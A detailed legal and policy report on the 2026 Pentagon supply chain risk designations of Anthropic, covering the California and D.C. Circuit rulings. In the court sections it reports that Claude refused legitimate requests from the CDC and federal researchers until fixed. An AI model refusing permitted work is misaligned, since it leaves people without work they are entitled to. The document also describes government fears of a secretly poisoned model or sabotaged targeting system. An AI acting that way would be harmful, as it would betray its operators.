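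Trump's six-month deadline passed on 27 August, and two weeks later about a tenth of the classified work was still on Claude. This was a fairly short delay for a change affecting intelligence analysis and operational planning during a war. The full transition time also gives a rough measure of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic, since replacing this one supplier took more than half a year even with several large competitors eager for the work.

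After the Washington court's ruling of 25 September, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). By early October the Pentagon had also removed Claude from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military find and track possible targets. Maven was probably one of the harder systems to remove it from, because Claude was a component of another company's product.

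Experienced users build instructions and routines around a particular model and learn where it tends to go wrong, so the most skilled users have the most to relearn when it is replaced. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, early in the transition. Staff would look for the mistakes Claude used to make while its replacement made different ones. For example, an analyst who had learned to double-check Claude's dates might miss a new model's errors in place names.

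### Contractors and Anthropic's other business

The designation required contractors to certify that they were not using Claude on Pentagon projects, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. This was narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced in February. An aircraft maker that used Claude to design a fighter part would have to stop under either rule. If it used Claude only to draft advertisements for its passenger jets, it could truthfully sign the certificate, but Hegseth's ban would still have prevented it from buying the service. The California court later blocked Hegseth's ban.

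Even the narrower rule takes some work to follow. A company would have to check more than its own subscriptions, because software it uses from other suppliers may also run on Claude. Many firms would probably find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep their defence work separate.

The rule took effect slowly in practice. In March, after the designation, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company was still using Claude for American military missions, Parameter reported. That may have been consistent with the Pentagon's phase-out, since the military was also still using the model. In November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors and subcontractors relying on Anthropic remained exposed to "legal risk and operational disruption" while the Washington designation stood.

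Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even the low end of that claim is at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 contract, so most of the claimed loss must have come from customers other than the Pentagon. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also dropped a planned investment in the company worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic still grew, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. The valuation shows that the exclusion had not crippled the company, though it does not disprove the claimed losses, since a company can lose a lot of business and still grow quickly. It may also show that a smaller developer would have found it harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

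### Mythos and the divided administration

A month after the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted Executive Order 14409. Officials wanted to understand, and in some cases use, a product from a company they had excluded. Michael told a conference that Mythos was a "national security moment" but that Anthropic would not become a Pentagon vendor, according to MeriTalk. In May he told CNBC that the model was a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

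The Pentagon's concern that Claude might refuse combat tasks was little reason to avoid using Mythos, a related model, to repair software, a use Anthropic encouraged. The fear of a poisoned model is harder to reconcile with interest in Mythos. A developer that might sabotage a targeting system could also sabotage a tool that searches government networks for weaknesses, perhaps by making it overlook some of them.

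The Commerce Department was meanwhile working with Anthropic under its renegotiated testing agreement, and the difference between the departments became public in September. A day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on Anthropic, Michael reaffirmed that the company was a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Curi (2026) concluded in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Departments can have different needs, and only the Pentagon wanted Claude for weapons, but a company trying to determine its standing with the federal government would still have received conflicting answers from officials in the same week.

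### Michael's position in November 2026

Michael defended the exclusion again on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War," he said, and added that a federal appeals court had confirmed it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces much of the interview, notes that Anthropic's shares were already falling that morning towards their initial price of $83. Steve Bannon, who had supported mandatory testing of AI models, complained about the timing and said the administration needed to coordinate its messages better.

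Michael based his explanation on Anthropic's terms of service, which he said prohibited uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. He said the company did not "want to do the things that we need them to do". "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked. He reasoned that if neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers could use Claude for their main work, the company was a risk to the supply chain.

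In March he had made a somewhat different argument on the same network, saying that Claude would "pollute" the military supply chain because Anthropic had built its own policy preferences into the model, which could leave troops with ineffective equipment (Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon’s supply chain, a top official says* (2026)). That argument concerned how a deployed model might behave, whereas by November he was emphasising what customers were allowed to do with it. Usage restrictions are a problem for a buyer who needs the model for a prohibited task, but the buyer knows about them in advance and can plan around them. Hidden defects are more dangerous and better fit the ordinary meaning of a supply chain risk.

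Michael's list of forbidden uses was also longer than the one Amodei had given in February. Amodei named only two exceptions, said Claude already supported operational planning, and called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracies. Michael may have been referring to Anthropic's general terms for commercial customers, which could be stricter than the terms it offered the Pentagon. If so, his point is somewhat convincing for contractors, who might buy Claude on those terms, but less so as a description of what Anthropic had refused the Pentagon.

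CNBC also asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. The spokesperson's earlier statement had been unqualified. Michael may have been speaking loosely, but his answer left open the possibility that some part of the Pentagon still used Claude for other work.

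## The California case: the designation ruled unlawful

Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and many civilian agencies in federal court in San Francisco on 9 March 2026. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She did not decide whether the military should be free to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. She noted in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for a supplier that did not restrict these uses.

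The case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (No. 26-cv-01996), concerned three measures that went further:

- Trump's post of 27 February telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology;
- Hegseth's post about an hour later, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company;
- the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic under Section 3252, dated 3 March.

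### What Section 3252 allows

Congress wrote the provision into the defence authorisation act for 2011 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The provision lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from "covered systems", information systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. The exclusion can extend to subcontractors whose products go into those systems, but not to equipment that a contractor happens to buy while doing the work.

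The secretary can use this power only against a supply chain risk. Congress defined that as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a covered system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it, to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

A contractor facing an ordinary ban from federal work gets notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 has no such procedure. Lin thought this was presumably because most hostile suppliers would be foreigners without a constitutional right to one. Congress and the Pentagon put other checks in its place. The table compares those checks with the records the government gave the court, as Lin described them in her August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

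| Required step | What the Pentagon's records contained |
|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | A statement by two senior officials that they had done so |
| Obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | A four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering |
| Determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | A statement to that effect, with no discussion of any alternative |
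| Explain to congressional committees which alternatives the Pentagon considered and why they would not work | Six identical letters without that explanation |

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael wrote his memorandum while negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and dated it 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. In it he described a risk that had grown in stages. According to Michael, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and had then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It had used the talks for publicity and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, although their contract allowed that use. Michael concluded that such a company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, or deliver it with hidden flaws.

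He gave more detail in later statements to the court. The "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The questioning was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a military software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem.

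A commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier for permission, and the disease centre's experience shows that Claude can refuse legitimate work. Those are good reasons to choose another supplier, but not evidence that Anthropic would secretly damage a military system.

Anthropic also disputed that it could disable Claude at all. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business, told the court that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. To update Claude, Anthropic had to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. That weakens the fear that a built-in safeguard would stop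 Claude in mid-battle, though a model's training can still lead it to refuse a request.

The government's explanation then changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers said that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned" before delivery.

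### The preliminary injunction

To get a preliminary injunction, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win the case and would meanwhile suffer harm that a court could not easily repair. At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer largely gave up defending Hegseth's ban on contractors. He said he knew of no statute that authorised the ban, and agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Asked why Hegseth had announced it, he answered, "I don't know." He still declined to accept an order blocking it, because the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation".

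He also described the formal designation narrowly, saying a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system without violating the designation, as long as the contractor did not supply Claude itself. Few contractors could have inferred this from Hegseth's post. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about doing business with the company, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled.

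Two days later Lin granted the injunction. She reasoned that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they could have stopped using Claude. Trump's instruction would have kept the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, and Hegseth's would have disqualified a defence contractor whose customer service chatbot ran on it. She thought such broad measures looked like punishment. She found nothing in the statute to support the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government.

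Michael called the order a "disgrace" and said it would disrupt Hegseth's ability to conduct operations with the partners he chose, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). However, the court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) stated that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch suppliers by lawful means.

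The government then had four months to strengthen its case, and it produced more of its records, including the emails between Amodei and Michael. At a hearing on 30 July, Lin said the record had "in some ways" become worse for the government, FedScoop reported in *Record 'has gotten worse for the government' in Anthropic dispute, judge says*.

### Why the statute did not fit

In August Lin decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about any fact that mattered. Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

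The government's better argument was that Anthropic's hostile statements and its questions about the use of Claude showed that it might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. The government also argued that the court should be "most deferential" because predicting such risks was the Pentagon's special expertise. The statute gives this some support because it refers to a "risk", so officials need not wait for an attack.

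Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but said that even the greatest deference could not make up for the missing evidence. Many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that made a company an adversary, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult, and the statutory limits would have no effect.

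The government called the missing steps harmless errors. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. The failure to discuss alternatives mattered most. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude, so the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through its normal procurement powers. Its lawyers replied that this would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That was a fair concern, because much of the military's access to Claude came through Palantir, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. Lin also pointed out that the ordinary rules on banned contractors cover many subcontracts.

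She also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without a reasoned basis. The government argued that Hegseth was entitled to have a preference before the formal process began, citing a case in which the Supreme Court accepted a decision that followed six weeks of reconsideration. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons on the Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on the Tuesday.

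### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for what they say, even with measures that would be lawful if taken for another reason. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. Even if Anthropic showed all this, the government could win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

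The government argued first that contract negotiations are business, not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had spoken publicly about how far the government should use AI in war and surveillance, which is a matter of public concern even if a contract was also at stake. The government did not dispute the second point. Trade associations and 38 employees of AI companies had told the court that the measures were discouraging others from speaking.

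Lin relied mainly on the government's own words to establish its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had cited the company's conduct in the press as one reason its risk had risen. Lin also considered the timing, since Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February. Before the argument became public, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force.

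The government replied that it had acted because of Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. They noted that Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without any penalty. They also said that officials kept negotiating after he spoke out, which would have been unlikely if his speech were the problem.

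Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February is good evidence for this account. Two days before Amodei's statement, though after weeks of press coverage of the dispute, he told Anthropic that he would designate it unless it accepted "all lawful uses". But the ultimatum weakens the government's case under Section 3252, because a supplier that might sabotage a weapons system would still be a risk after signing a contract. The government's lawyers later weakened the case further by telling the court that the Pentagon feared a poisoned model "regardless" of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the terms, which meant that its refusal alone did not explain them.

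Three other actions persuaded her that officials did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The email is the most damaging, because Michael had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" two days earlier.

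The government also asked for a more lenient test, meant for cases where the state acts as an employer or a buyer. Under that test, from the 1968 Supreme Court case *Pickering*, a judge weighs the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply because officials had gone well beyond ending a contract. She also held that Anthropic would win under it anyway because the measures were far broader than any security need. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

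The finding on motive is probably more open to challenge than the finding on the statute. Motive is often a question for trial, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean pressure through the press, since the private talks had been polite, but Trump's next words were about forcing the Pentagon to obey Anthropic's terms of service. Michael's references to the press support Lin's reading more clearly. Even if an appeals court ordered a trial on motive, Lin's rulings that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition and that the Pentagon skipped required steps could still stand.

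### Notice and a chance to respond

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment right to fair procedure. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, but the company saw the factual case against it only after it had sued. The government said Anthropic could have asked the Pentagon to reconsider or gone to court afterwards. Those options can be enough in an emergency, but the government had not shown that there was one. It also had little basis for claiming secrecy, because it had filed its whole record publicly.

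She drew on a ruling that the federal appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier. That court held that the Pentagon, which had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", should have given the company notice and a chance to answer the unclassified evidence. In Anthropic's case a hearing might have changed the result, because the company could have explained that it had no access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

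### What the permanent injunction covers

Lin put the exact terms in a separate order, but her opinion settles the main questions about its reach.

| Measure | Effect of the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's instruction to all agencies | Agencies that acted on it may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Set aside; the Pentagon may not enforce it |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Set aside; the Pentagon may not enforce it |
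| Designation under FASCSA | Not affected |
| The Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers | Not affected; it may also end contracts with Anthropic lawfully |

The injunction therefore applies to the president's instruction only through the agencies. Trump was not a defendant, and Lin issued no order against him. She rejected Anthropic's claim that he had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the instruction. She ruled against the instruction because it was retaliatory and came without notice, so a president might still direct agencies' purchases for a legitimate reason.

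Among the civilian agencies, the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments and four smaller agencies lost on speech, due process and lack of legal authority for their orders. Commerce, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission lost on speech and due process but not on legal authority, because the records did not show that they had made final decisions. The National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President had taken no part and won outright, so the injunction presumably does not bind them.

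The rulings had little effect on the Pentagon's own use of Claude. MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation* reported in the summer that the Pentagon kept removing the software while the March injunction was in force. Civilian agencies had more freedom to use Claude, and a government lawyer told Lin in July that some were trying it in pilot programmes or through other suppliers, according to FedScoop.

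The government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then had the appeal paused until the Washington court ruled in the FASCSA case. In her August ruling, Lin refused the government's request to suspend any permanent injunction for seven days, because the government had complied with the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm. It is not clear whether the government has appealed against the August ruling. Federal rules normally allow 60 days to appeal in a case of this kind, which would have ended on 26 October if counted from the date of the ruling.

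## The Washington case: the designation upheld

On 9 March 2026, the day it sued in San Francisco, Anthropic also filed a case in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). It asked the court to cancel the Pentagon's other supply chain risk designation, which Hegseth had based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The court refused, 2–1, on 25 September. Judge Lin had struck down the Section 3252 designation a month earlier, although Hegseth had made both designations on the same day and for largely the same reasons.

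### What section 4713 allows

Section 4713 of FASCSA lets the head of a federal agency exclude a supplier whose information technology poses a risk to national security. The agency can refuse to contract with the supplier and can stop its own contractors from subcontracting agency work to the supplier. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the agency head must first make two written findings: that national security requires the exclusion as a way to lower supply chain risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

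He must also notify the supplier and let it respond before he decides. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, he can act first, but he must then do both as soon as practicable. Section 3252 gives suppliers no such right.

Under FASCSA, a supplier challenges an exclusion directly in a federal appeals court, whereas challenges to agency decisions usually start in a district court. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that the supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. The Act bars other courts from reviewing the exclusion, so Anthropic could not challenge both designations in the same court.

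Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March, invoking the exception for urgent cases, and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's first petition became case No. 26-1049. The company also asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation, and told the court on 4 June that it had received the Pentagon's answer. A second petition, No. 26-1162, apparently challenges that answer. The court joined the two cases on 24 June and later denied both petitions.

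### The refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked the court on 11 March to suspend the designation while the case continued. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

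Lin had blocked the Section 3252 designation two weeks earlier, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under its other designation.

The judges sped up the case. At the hearing on 19 May, Henderson said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic. The company's lawyers had argued that without malice there was no supply chain risk, so the main question became what the statute meant.

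### The majority's reading of "manipulate"

FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote this definition to stop hostile states and other bad actors, and that it did not fit an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries.

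Katsas rejected that argument in an opinion joined by Rao, a fellow Trump appointee. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes his definitions of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"), neither of which requires a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how Claude operates and declines to allow some uses. Katsas concluded that the statute depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

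According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But he thought manipulation in this sense was a "certainty", because the company openly builds restrictions into its models.

The wording gives Katsas some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others do not require malice. It also wrote "any person" where Section 3252 refers to an "adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and readers normally take such a general phrase to cover further acts of the same kind. His definition is also very broad, since every programmer arranges and controls how software operates.

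Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. He acknowledged that hearings and floor speeches cannot settle what a law means, but argued that they can help judges understand what problem Congress was trying to solve.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, whom President George H.W. Bush appointed, agreed with Anthropic about the definition. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the Act's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". In her view a supply chain risk comes from "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company that states its limits in a contract and tells customers that its model will refuse some requests is not deceiving anyone.

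She also objected to what the majority's "sterilized definition" would mean for other suppliers. Under it, she argued, a contractor would become a supply chain risk as soon as it could enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her on the choice a contractor would then face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

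Suppose a company sells survey drones to the Pentagon and has openly programmed them to stay away from civilian airports, even if an officer wants to fly a route near one. Under Katsas's definitions, the company has manipulated the product to deny a function, but under Henderson's it has done so only if it hid the restriction or meant to harm the military.

The majority's supporters could answer that the definition is only the first step. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the drone maker was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work, and a court could reject an unreasonable finding. Those conditions would probably protect the drone maker, because the Pentagon could ask for a different version or buy another drone. How much they protect suppliers in general depends on how closely judges examine the secretary's reasons.

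### The evidence the majority accepted

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that courts owe "more deference" to the Pentagon when it assesses national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges thought they should resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favour for the same reason. Under that standard, Katsas found "ample support" for the exclusion in three kinds of evidence.

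- **Training.** Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and has disabled certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Katsas reasoned that it could enforce its contract terms in the same way.
- **Refusals.** Claude had refused government users more than once. In one case it would not answer researchers' questions at a federal agency.
- **Doubts about an operation.** An Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Press reports that Anthropic itself put in the record identified it as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

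The third item alarmed the Pentagon and the contractor that supplied it with Claude. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the opinion on "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

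The refusals are evidence that a trained restriction can block legitimate government work, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The operation is weaker evidence. Steptoe says Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms, while Katsas more cautiously describes a dispute over whether the terms barred it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

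The government also dropped one of its original claims, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov once it was running on military systems. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. This contradicts Lin's findings less than it appears to. She found that Anthropic enforced its military limits only by contract and could not change a model the Pentagon was already running, while Katsas was concerned with what the company could build into the next version.

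The Pentagon's case has a gap because its staff and cloud providers test each new version before using it. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse autonomous targeting, a test of autonomous targeting would probably reveal it. Claude's behavior in rare combat situations is harder to test, and a deferential court may let the Pentagon decide how much of that risk to accept.

### The skipped procedures

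Hegseth decided first and notified Anthropic afterwards. His claim of urgency had some basis, because the United States had just gone to war with Iran. But the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the software and kept using it in the meantime. According to Anthropic's later petition, the military had been using Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, so it had not just learned that Claude's use was restricted.

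The majority held that any procedural shortfalls were harmless. According to the petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority reasoned that an earlier process "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". The two sides had negotiated for weeks, and Anthropic had given its final refusal on 26 February. If that refusal created the risk, Hegseth would have learned nothing new from a few more days of letters.

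Lin had refused to excuse the missing steps under Section 3252. Unlike the majority, she was asking whether Anthropic might commit sabotage, and the company had something useful to tell the Pentagon about that. An awkward result of the majority's approach is that the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the easier it is to show that hearing from the supplier would have made no difference.

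The judges also rejected Anthropic's argument that Hegseth had less drastic options than immediate exclusion. On due process, they held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. Lin, however, thought a chance to object afterwards was not enough without a real emergency. The procedures under the two statutes were not identical, but the courts took noticeably different views of how soon a supplier must get a hearing.

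### The two statutes compared

The definitions share much of their wording, and the differences explain most of the two results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 of FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or subvert it in another way | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
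| Notice to the supplier | None required | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable after it in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Bad motive needed | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |

It is undisputed that Anthropic refused to remove two limits from its contract, said so publicly, and trains Claude to decline some requests. Under Section 3252, a court has to ask whether those facts make Anthropic an adversary that might secretly damage a military system. Lin found no evidence that they did. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, the court asks whether Anthropic controls what Claude will do and might use that control to withhold a function the military wants. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the answer is almost automatically yes.

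Both laws would cover real sabotage. A supplier that hid code in an update to disable a missile system would be acting as an adversary under Section 3252 and manipulating the product under Section 4713. The results differ only for a supplier that restricts its product openly and for reasons it considers good.

Katsas therefore did not need to disagree with Lin about Section 3252. According to Steptoe, the majority did not dispute her view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive or her finding that Anthropic had none. It held that Congress had written a broader law in 2018. Henderson answered that Congress had meant the same kind of threat in both laws.

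If the majority is right, FASCSA makes Section 3252 much less important for the Pentagon. A secretary who cannot prove hostility under Section 3252 can use FASCSA, the newer law, to keep the same company out of the same systems. Congress may have intended that, and it included a right to notice in FASCSA that Section 3252 lacks. But under the majority's approach to harmless errors, a supplier may get little benefit from that right.

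### Where the courts disagree

The two courts applied the same constitutional rule to Anthropic's retaliation claim and reached opposite conclusions. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but found no link between the two. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported more regulation of AI.

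Relying largely on what officials had said and when they acted, Lin had found that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's measures. She called the government's explanation an "empty invocation of national security", as quoted by CCIA.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the two statutes. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February weakened the government's case under Section 3252, because a saboteur would still be dangerous after signing a contract. The ultimatum makes sense under the majority's reading of FASCSA, in which the restriction itself was the risk and Anthropic could have removed that risk by agreeing to the term.

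The courts may also have had different speech in mind. Katsas's summary refers to Anthropic's support for regulation, which Amodei had expressed for years without being punished. Lin concentrated on Amodei's public statement about this dispute, which is easier to connect to a designation announced the next day.

The two courts also reviewed somewhat different measures. Lin also reviewed Trump's instruction to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and their breadth looked to her like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work. A judge could consistently find that officials meant the instruction and the ban to punish Anthropic, and the exclusion to protect military systems. That does not fully reconcile the rulings, because Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

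The record supports both views. The negotiations and the ultimatum suggest that the Pentagon mainly wanted the contract term. The officials' words suggest that Anthropic's publicity made them angrier and perhaps harsher. The legal question is whether they would have gone as far without the publicity. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon made it easier for the government to win on that question in Washington. Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute, so it does not indicate how she would have decided this claim.

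### What contractors must do now

The FASCSA designation remains in force. Lin's injunction covers only the other measures, so Asianet Newsable was wrong to report after the ruling that the injunction kept the ban lifted. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a law firm post in National Law Review, advises contractors to keep treating the designation as "an active compliance requirement".

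| Use of Anthropic's products | Position after September 2026 |
|---|---|
| In a product or service supplied to the Pentagon | Barred |
| As a tool for carrying out Pentagon contract work | Barred by the chief information officer's order |
| On a system that the Pentagon has restricted, but for unrelated work | Disputed |
| In work for a civilian agency | Outside the Pentagon's designation; depends on the contract |
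| In purely commercial work | Allowed |

A government lawyer told Lin in March that contractors could still write software with Claude Code, but he was describing the Section 3252 designation. The FASCSA exclusion covers the use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, so it would be risky for a contractor to rely on what he said.

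Contractors may have to certify that they comply, and a false certification can itself create legal trouble. They therefore need to check for indirect uses of Claude and read the wording of each certification closely. A company that has removed Claude only from its Pentagon work could not truthfully certify that it does not use Claude at all.

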